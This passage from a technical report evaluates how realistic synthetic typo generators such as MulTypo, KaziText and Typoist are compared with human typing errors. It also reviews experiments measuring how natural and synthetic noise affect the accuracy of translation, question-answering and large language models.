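Users of such tools choose the noise rate and can easily set it higher than any human typist's. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (2024) describes a medical test set with typos in half the sentences about symptoms and medical history. The researchers acknowledge that real text rarely has so many typos and say they made the test hard on purpose.

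A low setting can also be misleading. *An Unsupervised method for OCR Post-Correction and Spelling Normalisation for Finnish* (2020) uses a random generator with a "noise rate" of 0.07. The program multiplies this rate by the length of the word and applies the result separately as the chance of a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. For a five-letter word each chance is 35 percent, so the program alters about 73 percent of words that long (1 − 0.65³).

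### How MulTypo works

MulTypo is the program behind the multilingual tests by Zhao and colleagues, which they presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026. It is the most carefully specified keyboard-aware generator of recent years, and supports 12 languages. For each text it takes these steps:

1. **Count.** Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate and round to the nearest whole number.
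2. **Word.** Draw a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, leaving out numbers and one-letter words.
3. **Position.** Draw a letter in that word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between.
4. **Operation.** Choose an insertion with probability 15.25 percent, or a replacement, deletion or swap with probability 28.25 percent each.
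5. **Repeat.** Halve the weight of the altered word and go back to step 2 until the text has enough typos.

Suppose a text has only two words, of four and nine letters. Their weights are 2 and 3, so the longer word gets the first typo with probability 3/5, or 60 percent. If it does, its weight drops to 1.5, and the shorter word is then more likely to get a second typo, with probability 2/3.5, or 57 percent.

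The typo rate can be slightly higher than the share of words altered, because a word can contain more than one typo. In a sentence of ten equally long words, a rate of 70 percent produces seven typos in about six different words.

For a five-letter word such as "needs", MulTypo's position weights give the second letter a 17 percent chance of being picked, the third 22, the fourth 28 and the last 33. If the program picks the d, it can delete it, replace it with s or f, the keys on either side, or insert one of those two after it. It cannot swap the d with the s that follows, because it swaps only letters typed by different hands, and the left hand types both. When a swap is impossible, the program has to choose another operation, so the actual share of swaps must be lower than 28.25 percent.

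Some of these rules fit the records of human errors better than others. The rule that never changes the first letter fits finished text better than live conversation. The rule that favours later letters fits Baba and Suzuki's lists less well than the search logs in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, where typos were more common towards the end of the query.

MulTypo's replacement rule is its narrowest, because it only swaps a letter for a neighbour in the same row. In Lessenberry's typewriter data, 43 percent of wrong letters were same-row neighbours of the right one, so MulTypo could not have produced the other 57 percent. Its insertions also come from neighbouring keys, so it doubles a letter only when the neighbour happens to match the next letter. People double letters easily, by tapping a key twice or misremembering a spelling.

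### Models fitted to collections of errors

Instead of writing rules, researchers can estimate probabilities from pairs of errors and corrections. The classic framework is the noisy channel, which treats a misspelling as a word that became garbled on its way to the page. Given a misspelling s, a spelling corrector looks for the word w that maximises

P(w) × P(s | w),

where P(w) is how common the word is and P(s | w) is the chance that someone who means w writes s. A generator needs only the second factor. It starts from w and draws a misspelling s with that probability.

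The quality of the imitation depends on how the model computes P(s | w). The estimates for "acress" earlier in this report allow one single-letter edit per word. Eric Brill and Robert Moore, two Microsoft researchers, proposed a richer version in 2000. Their model cuts the word into pieces R₁ to Rₖ and the misspelling into the same number of pieces T₁ to Tₖ, and uses

P(s | w) ≈ max [P(T₁ | R₁) × P(T₂ | R₂) × … × P(Tₖ | Rₖ)],

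where the maximum is over all ways of cutting up the two strings. A piece can have several letters. "Naturally" and "nacherly" are five single-letter edits apart, so a model that treats each edit as a separate accident makes the misspelling almost impossible. Brill and Moore's model can cut the words into na-tur-all-y and na-cher-l-y. It then needs only two unusual steps, "cher" for "tur" and "l" for "all", and both can be fairly common among people who spell by ear.

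*Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* describes a simpler fitted generator, built for the search function of the software company HubSpot. The researchers looked for pairs of queries that one user had typed within ten searches of each other and that were one Damerau-Levenshtein edit apart. If one query was at least 15 times as popular as the other, they kept the pair and treated the more popular query as correct. After further filtering, they had 195,665 pairs from 94 million queries.

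The HubSpot team used these to count how often each operation occurs, where in the query it falls and which letters replace which. The generator draws from the three sets of counts, but separate counts don't record how the three are related. If people drop letters mostly in the middle of words and replace them mostly at the end, a generator that draws the operation and the position independently will not reproduce that difference.

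KaziText, the generator by Náplava and colleagues, covers far more than typing errors. It has eight groups of errors:

- missing accents and other diacritics
- wrong capitals
- spelling, including slips that produce another word, such as "brake" for "break"
- wrong prefixes and suffixes
- punctuation
- missing or extra spaces
- word order
- common phrase errors, such as "the" for "a"

The error probabilities come from counting corrections in texts that teachers or annotators have marked up. Each group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or people learning German, has its own profile. The user can switch groups of errors on and off, or scale all the probabilities to reach a chosen noise rate.

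KaziText also copies how unevenly errors are spread. Náplava and colleagues measured how much the error rate varies from sentence to sentence, and the program draws each sentence's rate from that distribution. As in real writing, some sentences therefore have no errors and others have many. MulTypo, by contrast, puts exactly one typo into every ten-word sentence when its rate is set to 10 percent.

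The weakness of KaziText is its data. Native speakers wrote only 988 of the roughly 129,000 English sentences it is based on. Those 988 sentences contain perhaps a thousand errors of all kinds, including grammar, given their error rate of 4.7 percent of tokens (here words and punctuation marks). That is too few to estimate eight groups of errors well. The many sentences by learners are a doubtful guide to what a fluent speaker types into a chatbot.

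Even a well-fitted generator may be unrealistic by design. Martynov and colleagues copied the error statistics of Russian social media posts, then multiplied the number of errors per sentence by ten to give their spelling corrector more training examples. *KeySense* fits a touchscreen generator to where people's fingertips land around each key, then evens out the edit distances so that severe errors are about as common as mild ones. Both choices make sense for training, but a benchmark built from the output would misrepresent how often people make errors or how severe those errors are.

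### Neural generators and language models told to type badly

A neural network can learn to corrupt text without anyone defining types of error, usually through back-translation. Researchers take the pairs of wrong and corrected sentences that would normally train a corrector, and train the network to turn the correct sentence into the wrong one. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) describes this as another noisy channel, with the network in place of a table of probabilities. Back-translation suits errors that are hard to put into rules. *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) uses it because writing rules for 25 types of learner error would take a long time and still miss many cases.

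If the network always produced its most likely output, it would repeat the same few common errors, so researchers sample from its probabilities or add noise to its search for the best output. Some also filter the results. The survey mentions a method that uses a language model to check that the corrupted sentence is less probable than the original, since otherwise the change may have improved the sentence.

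Neural generators can make errors that no person would. *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) reports a manual check in which many errors did not resemble human ones. In one case, the network changed "better" to "downward" in "The situation with other types is not much better". Keyboard-aware programs are cruder, but they can't make this kind of error because they never replace a whole word.

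The newest method is to ask a language model to write like a careless person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses models to play the user in conversations with a chatbot. One persona types "quickly and carelessly". Its instructions specify swapped letters, missing letters, accidental double letters and missed spaces in about one word in five, with no corrections.

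A rate of one word in five means six errors in a 30-word message, about 26 times the rate in the written advice that Kleinberg and colleagues checked. Suh and colleagues drew the persona at random from a pool of four or five, so the average over all conversations would be 4 or 5 percent of words if the model followed the instruction. That is close to the estimate for web searches. But the errors would be concentrated in a minority of conversations, and a model may not follow a numerical instruction accurately. It may also overuse well-known typos such as "teh", which the instructions give as an example.

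Suh and colleagues also trained a simulator on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, so that it could learn real typing habits along with other features of the messages. They tested it on messages from users whose conversations were not in the training data. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, fell from 7.43 to 4.22 for their 14-billion-parameter model. This is a sound test, but it covers the whole message, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from predicting typos better.

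In their main test, they trained one chatbot against each simulator and had 283 people compare the results. The chatbot that used the trained simulator beat the original chatbot 58 percent of the time, while the one that used a plain role-playing model beat it 51 percent of the time. This is good evidence for learning from real users, though again not for any particular way of generating typos.

### MulTypo's naturalness ratings

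Zhao and colleagues took the unusual step of asking people whether their typos look real. They compared MulTypo with a baseline that uses the same four operations but ignores the keyboard layout. In each language, raters saw 30 sentences, 15 from each program, and marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural. Each program's 15 sentences included five at each typo rate of 10, 40 and 70 percent. At least 15 people rated the sentences in each language.

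The table gives the average number of sentences, out of 15, that raters judged natural in half of the 12 languages.

| Language | MulTypo | Layout-blind baseline | Raters with only basic knowledge of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 | 0 of 28 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 | 8 of 15 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 | 2 of 15 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 | 4 of 15 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 | 3 of 15 |
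| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 | 4 of 15 |

MulTypo did significantly better than the baseline in every language except Arabic, where the baseline did slightly but not significantly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their program may miss something specific to Arabic.

The instructions given to raters partly explain the large English result. They defined natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors influenced by the layout or by adjacent keys as the example. The two programs also differ mainly in their use of adjacent keys. The ratings therefore show that people can recognise neighbouring-key errors when told to look for them, but are much weaker evidence that MulTypo's errors resemble human errors in general. A rater who followed the instructions closely might have marked "nacherly" as unnatural, although a person wrote it.

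The gap was largest for Armenian, although more than half of the raters knew only basic Armenian. They seem unlikely to have recognised adjacent keys on an Armenian keyboard, so they may have identified the baseline from some cruder sign.

Zhao and colleagues gave the same task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also rated MulTypo as more natural in nearly every language. But the model received the same instructions as the human raters, so its ratings rely on the same definition of "natural" and add little independent support.

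The ratings would have been far more informative if they had also covered sentences with real human typos. English raters accepted two thirds of MulTypo's sentences, which would match human typing on this test if they accepted real typos at the same rate, but fall well short if they accepted nearly all of them. The high typo rates also lowered the average, since raters found sentences less natural the more typos they contained, and ten of the 15 sentences had a rate of 40 or 70 percent.

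Ratings of this kind have a more basic limit. Raters judge each sentence by itself, so they can't see how often a program makes each error, and a plausible typo may still be a rare one. A program that made every typo by swapping letters could get a perfect score, because people do write "teh" and "wrok", but its mix of errors would be very different from theirs. The expected robustness gap depends on how often each error occurs.

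### Comparing the statistics of generated and human errors

The weakest statistical check is coverage, the share of human errors that fall into the generator's categories. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five types of synthetic error account for 96.2 percent of 729,755 annotated errors in Korean keyboard and voice input. This shows that people make these kinds of errors, but not that the program produces them in the same proportions as people do. High coverage is also easy to reach with broad categories. For example, insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps cover nearly every English typo, even if a program picks the letters at random.

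Comparing frequencies is more demanding. The next table compares MulTypo's mix of operations with two records of human errors: the HubSpot search queries, and the errors that people using Google's Gboard phone keyboard left in their text. The Gboard figures are from Shi and colleagues, who recounted part of Palin and colleagues' phone data with a separate category for swaps. The last row shows Shi and colleagues' simulation of the same typists.

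| Source | Extra letter | Wrong letter | Missing letter | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo, intended shares | 15% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Equal chances | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Search queries | 33% | 39% | 18% | 11% |
| Gboard typists | 26% | 47% | 25% | 2% |
| Simulated Gboard typists | 0.3% | 99% | 1% | 0.2% |

A single number can summarise how far apart two rows are. If p and q are the shares of each operation in the two rows, then

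D = ½ × Σ |p − q|

is the share of typos that would have to change operation to make the rows equal. Between MulTypo and the search queries, D is 28 percent. Between equal chances and the search queries it is only 22 percent, so by this measure Zhao and colleagues' chosen mix is no improvement on treating the four operations alike. The Gboard typists give the same ranking, at 29 and 23 percent.

MulTypo probably matches human typos better than its intended shares suggest, because some of its swaps fail. If half the swaps failed and the other operations took their place equally, D for the search queries would fall to about 19 percent. The search record is also biased, because the HubSpot team dropped pairs in which one query was the beginning of the other. Such pairs are often unfinished searches, but dropping them also removed typos that add or lose a final letter.

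Shi and colleagues have made the most thorough comparison of generated and human error rates. Their program, Typoist, simulates someone copying a phrase on a phone. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning to be fast and accurate, selects where to look and which key to aim for. The errors come from limits on the simulated typist's abilities. The fingertip lands less precisely when it moves faster. The chance of forgetting a letter grows with the time t since the typist last checked the text, as 1 − e^(−kt). The typist can also overlook an error during a check, especially if the check is short.

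How closely Typoist matches human errors depends heavily on the group of typists. For young adults who were not allowed to correct mistakes, Typoist left out 0.16 percent of letters, compared with 0.17 percent for the humans. It typed 2.5 percent of letters wrong, compared with 3.5 percent for the humans. For older people, it matched the human rate of missing letters but produced extra letters at only about a tenth of the human rate.

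Statistical tests also gave mixed results for typists who could make corrections. For 30 Finnish typists, six of seven measures favoured no difference between simulated and human typing, but the support was weak. Shi and colleagues give odds for five of those six measures in their main text, ranging from 1.7 to 1 up to 3.3 to 1. For the Gboard typists, only two of the seven measures favoured no difference.

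Shi and colleagues had tuned Typoist to the same groups used in these tests. For typists who could make corrections, they tuned it to match typing speed, overall error rate and use of backspace. They did not tune it to match the mix of operations, so that comparison is a fairer test, and the simulation of Gboard typists fails it badly. Nearly all the errors the simulation leaves in the text are wrong letters, compared with about half of those that human typists leave.

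A stricter test would hold back some of the human data. Researchers could fit a generator to half of the participants in a keystroke log, use it to corrupt the sentences that the other half copied, and compare its errors with the ones those participants made, by operation, position, letter pair and number of errors per sentence. Dhakal and colleagues' log is easily large enough for this. Nobody appears to have published such a test for MulTypo, KaziText or any other generator of typos for robustness benchmarks.

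### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier can look for differences between real and generated errors that no one thought to measure when comparing statistics. Researchers would take sentences with real errors, correct them, and have a generator put new errors into the corrected versions. They would then train a classifier on some of the sentences and test whether it can tell real errors from generated ones in the rest. Using the same sentences for both sets keeps the classifier from telling them apart by topic or style. An accuracy near 50 percent would mean the classifier had found no difference.

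The two kinds of test are closely related because, with equal numbers of real and generated typos, the best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D now covers every feature available to the classifier. For MulTypo's intended shares and the search queries, D is 28 percent based on the operation alone, so a classifier could identify the source of a single typo 64 percent of the time without using the letters. It would do better with several typos from the same source.

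Classifiers can detect generated text that people mistake for human writing. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) compared the two on passages of ordinary prose, some written by people and some by a language model. The expert raters' median accuracy was 74 percent, below that of the best classifier. People noticed errors of meaning more easily, while classifiers detected statistical patterns. If the same is true of typos, a program that imitates them could fool every human rater and still be easy for a classifier to detect.

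Nobody seems to have published such a test of a typo generator. The closest work is on grammatical errors. *Evaluation of large-scale synthetic data for Grammar Error Correction* (2022) sorts generated errors by whether a person would plausibly make them. Its examples of realistic errors come from collections of human writing. Its unrealistic examples are deliberately absurd substitutions, such as "associating" for "abandon", where a person might have written "abandoning". A classifier trained on such examples can remove nonsensical errors, but it will not detect when a generator makes plausible errors too often.

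A classifier's results would also need interpretation. MulTypo never alters the first letter of a word, so a single first-letter error would be enough to identify a sentence as coming from a person. That difference might barely affect a language model's score, or it might affect it a great deal, because the start of a word often determines how the rest splits into tokens. Only scoring the same model on both sets of sentences would show how much it matters.

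## Experiments that put natural and synthetic noise on the same model

Belinkov and Bisk made an early comparison of natural and synthetic noise, using machine translation. They took transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, corrupted them in several ways, and translated them into English with three systems, all older than today's language models. Char2char reads and writes single characters, and Nematus works with fragments of words. The third, charCNN, which Belinkov and Bisk trained themselves, represents each word by its letters and is the only one they tested on French.

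Their hybrid noise came from Wikipedia edit histories for French, from learners' essays for Czech and from both kinds of source for German. They also made four kinds of synthetic noise:

- **Swap:** exchange two neighbouring letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- **Middle scramble:** shuffle all letters except the first and last ("nisoe").
- **Full scramble:** shuffle all the letters ("iones").
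- **Keyboard:** replace one letter with an adjacent key ("noide").

The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation.

| Language and system | Clean | Hybrid noise | Swap | Keyboard | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
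| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

Human errors look much milder than synthetic ones in every row, but the noise rates were very different. The French list of human errors covered only 41 percent of the words in the test, while the keyboard program altered nearly all of them.

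### Loss per altered word

Human errors lowered the French score less than keyboard noise did in total, but more relative to the share of words altered. Human errors altered 41 percent of words and lowered the score by 25.12 points, or 0.61 points for each percent. Keyboard noise altered nearly 100 percent of words and lowered the score by 34.28 points, or 0.34 points for each percent. By this measure, a human error did about 1.8 times as much harm as a keyboard typo.

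That calculation is unfair to the human errors, because the first errors in a text cost more than later ones. BLEU is based on matching sequences of one to four words, and one wrong word spoils every sequence that contains it. Suppose each altered word ruins one word of the translation, and a share r of words is altered at random. A sequence of n words then survives with probability (1 − r)^n. BLEU takes the geometric mean over the four lengths, which gives

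BLEU(r) ≈ BLEU(0) × (1 − r)^2.5.

Under this formula, altering the first tenth of the words removes 23 percent of the score, while altering the last tenth removes 0.3 percent. Noise that alters every word will therefore show a lower average loss per word than noise that alters only a few, even if its typos are just as harmful.

A fairer comparison needs the score for keyboard noise at 41 percent of words, which has to be estimated:

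- If the loss is proportional to the number of altered words, the score would be 28.5.
- If each further percent of words removes the same fraction of the remaining score, it would be 21.7.
- If the score falls as steeply at first as in the formula but levels off at the measured 8.26, it would be 17.4.

The score with human errors was 17.42. Human errors were therefore either more harmful than keyboard typos or about equally harmful, depending on how the score falls as more words are altered. Belinkov and Bisk plotted German scores against the share of words altered and found that even small amounts of noise caused large drops. This suggests a steep curve, but the plot does not include keyboard noise.

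The two kinds of noise also affected different words. In German, the lists of human errors covered 40 percent of all words but only 25 percent of words with more than four letters. In Czech, the figures were 51 and 32 percent. Human errors therefore fell more often on short words, many of which matter little to the meaning, while the keyboard program altered long and short words alike.

The experiment is better evidence that frequent human errors harm translation. These errors lowered Google Translate's score from 43.3 to 16.7 on the French text and from 38.7 to 18.6 on the German. When Belinkov and Bisk accepted the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker for every mistake it detected, the scores rose only to 21.4 and 25.0. For the Czech text, the checker made the translation slightly worse.

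### Retyped questions against neighbouring keys

Ravichander and colleagues improved on this design in *NoiseQA* by putting both kinds of noise, the annotators' retyping errors and a program's neighbouring-key typos, into the same 1,190 questions. Four question-answering models then had to find the answers in clean passages. The scores are in F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

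| Model | Clean F1 | Loss on retyped questions | Loss on keyboard-aware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 3.63 | 14.18 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 2.06 | 11.58 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 2.82 | 11.02 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 1.05 | 7.45 |
| Average | 79.11 | 2.39 | 11.06 |

The program's typos cost 4.6 times as much as the annotators'. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this to the noise rate, since the program corrupted about 25 percent of words and the annotators about 9 percent. The rate explains most of the difference but perhaps not all of it. By the measured word error rates of 23.93 and 7.42 percent, the program made 3.2 times as many errors, which leaves a factor of about 1.4:

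4.6 ≈ 3.2 (more altered words) × 1.4 (more harm per altered word).

The program's typos could do more harm per word because of the kind of typo or because more of them fall in the same question. Of the retyped questions, 48.4 percent had no errors. The program left few questions intact, since at 25 percent per word a ten-word question has only about a 6 percent chance (0.75^10) of having no typos. If a model can usually handle one typo in a question but not three, the program's typos will do more harm per word even if each is no worse than a human one.

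The program also made only neighbouring-key errors, which people seem to make rarely. Ravichander and colleagues read 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers and found 124 unintended misspellings. They judged 31 of these to be typing slips, of which ten were missing letters, nine were swaps, and only one came from hitting a neighbouring key ("if" for "of"). The sample is small, and Lessenberry's typists hit neighbouring keys far more often, but people writing online can correct their errors before posting.

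The loss also depends on which words are misspelled. BERT's score fell by 6.7 points when all the function words, such as pronouns and articles, contained typos, and by 11.7 points when all the nouns and adjectives did. A program and a group of people with the same error rate could therefore cause quite different losses if they misspell different words.

### Keyboard-aware and layout-blind typos on current models

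Newer experiments hold the noise rate equal, but most compare two kinds of synthetic noise. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with MulTypo. At a typo rate of 10 percent, the average score fell by between 3.7 percent, for the largest Gemma model, and 9.9 percent, for the smallest. The size of the drop depended as much on the task as on the model. Qwen models lost almost nothing at a 10 percent typo rate on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, their scores fell from around 40 points to around 27 at a 70 percent typo rate.

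Zhao and colleagues tested whether keyboard layout matters by giving Qwen3-4B typos from MulTypo and from the layout-blind baseline at the same rates. The model consistently scored lower with the baseline's typos. The table gives the p-value for each difference, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of typo were equally harmful.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
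|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Belebele (reading) | 0.001 | 0.029 | Below 0.001 |
| Flores200 (translation) | 0.213 | 0.071 | Below 0.001 |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 0.133 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| XNLI (inference) | 0.665 | 0.621 | 0.768 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that layout matters most when a model has to generate text, especially when it has to reason. The results only partly support this. The difference is significant at every rate on Belebele, a multiple-choice test, but only at 70 percent in translation, where the model has to write a whole sentence.

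### Are models used to human typos?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with MulTypo's errors because their training data contains similar errors made by people. If so, models should cope at least as well with real human errors. The team's second experiment allows a rough test of this. They gave Gemma 3 4B typos from both programs and from the WikiTypo list of Wikipedia corrections, again at equal rates, in English, German, French and Hindi.

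| Typo rate and source | XNLI | Belebele | MMMLU | MGSM | Flores200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, layout-blind | 56.25 | 74.83 | 35.73 | 46.90 | 35.47 |
| 10%, WikiTypo | 57.65 | 73.07 | 37.80 | 53.30 | 35.20 |
| 10%, MulTypo | 55.83 | 76.58 | 43.43 | 53.80 | 35.35 |
| 40%, layout-blind | 48.83 | 63.20 | 33.20 | 26.00 | 30.16 |
| 40%, WikiTypo | 50.20 | 63.62 | 33.90 | 36.20 | 28.12 |
| 40%, MulTypo | 49.30 | 64.90 | 37.52 | 42.70 | 31.39 |
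| 70%, layout-blind | 40.67 | 56.20 | 30.62 | 12.00 | 24.21 |
| 70%, WikiTypo | 38.80 | 52.65 | 30.45 | 16.40 | 22.47 |
| 70%, MulTypo | 43.20 | 61.85 | 31.27 | 38.80 | 29.68 |

The results do not support the explanation. WikiTypo's errors did more harm than MulTypo's in 13 of the 15 comparisons. They did less harm than layout-blind typos in eight comparisons and more in seven, including every task except maths at the 70 percent rate. MulTypo did the least harm in 12 comparisons and ranked in the middle in only two, although Zhao and colleagues write that its results generally lie between the other two.

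This test does not isolate the effect of human errors, though. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, WikiTypo also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning. Such an edit can change the question, and familiarity with typos would not help a model recover the original. Errors drawn from a list can also affect only the words on that list, so they probably fell on different words than the programs' typos did.

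A simpler possible explanation for the large differences in maths is that the baseline changes numbers, which MulTypo leaves alone. Zhao and colleagues say only that the baseline ignores the keyboard layout, so it is unclear whether it changes numbers. If it does, many of its maths problems would be impossible to solve, which could explain much of the gap between 12.0 and 38.8 at the 70 percent rate.

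Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They replaced letters with either neighbouring keys or random letters, making the same number of edits each way and leaving numbers unchanged. Across five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters and six English benchmarks, neighbouring keys lowered scores by 3.07 percentage points and random letters by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant by their test, which treats five runs of each of five models as 25 independent results. Runs of the same model are probably not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

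Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap, as a conjecture. The QWERTY layout separates letters that often occur together, so hitting a neighbouring key tends to produce an unusual letter sequence, which is less likely to look like another word or token. An invented keyboard layout that also separates common letter pairs could help test this. If typos based on that layout did as little harm as QWERTY typos, the models' robustness to them could not come from having seen them in training.

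The type of edit mattered more than the choice of letter. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

| Typing error | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Random letter in place of the right one | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key in place of the right one | 5.0% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% |
| Extra neighbouring key | 2.1% |
| Letter doubled | 1.4% |
| Space missing | 0.9% |

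The four mildest errors keep all the original letters. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when an error destroyed the question's original tokens, and that adding new tokens alongside them did little harm. A program that only replaces letters, like the one in *NoiseQA*, therefore always makes the most harmful kind of typo in this table.

### Other measures of damage

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of replacing characters with random ones and with ones from neighbouring keys on four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They replaced a set share of characters in Wikipedia text and measured output divergence, which is the edit distance between what a model writes after the clean text and after the noisy text, divided by the length of the longer output. Zero means the outputs are identical. The figures below are for the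 smallest GPT-2 model.

| Characters replaced | Divergence, random characters | Divergence, neighbouring keys | Log-likelihood loss, random characters | Log-likelihood loss, neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.544 | 0.514 | 6.096 | 5.908 |
| 30% | 0.883 | 0.796 | 7.213 | 7.194 |
| 50% | 0.932 | 0.852 | 6.732 | 6.963 |

Random characters changed the output more at every rate, but the difference was small at 5 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of keyboard layout, because the random characters included capitals, digits and punctuation marks. A changed output isn't necessarily worse, since a model can continue the same text in many acceptable ways.

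The last two columns give the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. On this measure, the order reverses at 50 percent, and the loss for random characters is lower than at 30 percent. This is probably because badly damaged text breaks into many very short tokens, and guessing the next one from a small set is easier than guessing a whole word. Loss is therefore a poor guide to damage at high noise rates.

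In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) compared random character errors with imitations of people's spelling errors. They put the errors in the translation instruction and left the source text intact. They measured how closely translation quality tracked the similarity between the damaged instruction and the original, rather than matching noise rates. Across six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation was 0.77 for random errors and 0.49 for imitated spelling errors. Like Zhao and colleagues, they suggest that models have seen realistic errors in training.

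Their results give only weak support for this. People do spell by ear, but errors based on how words sound, such as "thees" for "this", had a correlation of 0.75, almost the same as random errors. A correlation also measures how consistently quality falls, not how far. Random errors covered a much wider range of damage, up to replacing every character, and a wider range by itself tends to raise a correlation.

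Reading the outputs showed that models often added remarks such as "here is your translation" or repeated the source sentence. The scoring penalised this extra text, so many low scores had little to do with bad translation. A robustness gap can therefore reflect the format of an answer as well as its content. Some models still translated correctly when the instruction was illegible, because the language names and the source text were intact.

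### Tests of larger commercial models

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares a leading 2026 model's performance on user messages containing real errors with its performance on corrected versions of the same messages. The available tests of large commercial models use generated typos. For example, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, applied MulTypo to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

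| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 50.1 |

GPT-5.2 lost less than one point at the 10 percent rate and about five at the 70 percent rate. At the 70 percent rate, its score fell much further on IFEval, from 78.4 to 52.9 percent. IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a required format. Small details matter more in such instructions, and a typo may make some of those details impossible to recover.

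*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports much larger losses at a similar noise rate. With keyboard noise in 10 percent of words, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points over four benchmarks, and 14.7 points when set to reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect in smaller models, where allowing reasoning recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors.

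Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. The same paper's results for GPT-4o come from 100 questions per benchmark, so a four-point drop is a net change of four questions. Keyboard noise lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, while swaps did not lower it. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, keyboard noise lowered the score by 4 points and swaps lowered it by 18. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the tasks really differ this much.

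The closest thing to a test with human errors is a check, reported in *Jais 3* (2026), of an earlier version of Jais, an Arabic-focused model. Native speakers gave the model questions they had altered themselves, and it recovered the intended meaning almost every time, except when words were replaced by other real words. But the speakers made these errors on purpose to test the model, rather than by accident. For Chinese, the READIN benchmark covers errors made with input methods.

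### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The right comparison depends on the question. To measure how much typing errors hurt users, researchers should give the model human errors at the rate people make them. To learn whether human or synthetic errors are more harmful, they need to keep several other factors the same for both.

Experiments that compare natural and synthetic noise should alter the same share of words with each, and make the same number of edits per word. Hu and colleagues found that three edits in each of 20 percent of words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50 percent, although the total number of edits was only a fifth higher. Errors should also be spread across sentences in the same way. In their tests, accuracy stayed flat until about 12 percent of words contained an error and then fell, so errors concentrated in a few messages can lower accuracy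 more than the same number spread across many.

A synthetic typo should go into the same word as the human error it is compared with. Otherwise, the result mixes the effect of the typo with the importance of the word, as in *NoiseQA*'s test of function words and nouns.

In a fair test, people who have not seen the original text should be able to tell what the writer meant equally often in the natural and synthetic versions. *Jais 3* separated misspellings with an obvious correction from those with several plausible ones, for which the model should ask for clarification when a guess could mislead. The test could sort its questions the same way.

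Researchers should not, however, match the noise by how many tokens it leaves intact. Breaking up tokens seems to be one of the main ways typos do harm, so matching on it could hide a real difference. Schmidtová and colleagues matched noise by similarity of meaning, which carries a related risk because they measured similarity with a neural network whose scores typos may also distort.

A test that meets these conditions could work as follows:

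1. Collect messages that contain natural errors, and correct them by hand to get clean versions.
2. Have a program misspell the same words in the clean versions, using the same number of edits.
3. Ask readers what the writer meant in each noisy version, and report unrecoverable messages separately.
4. Run the model on the clean, human and synthetic versions several times.

Running the test again with the program choosing its own words would show how much the choice of words matters.

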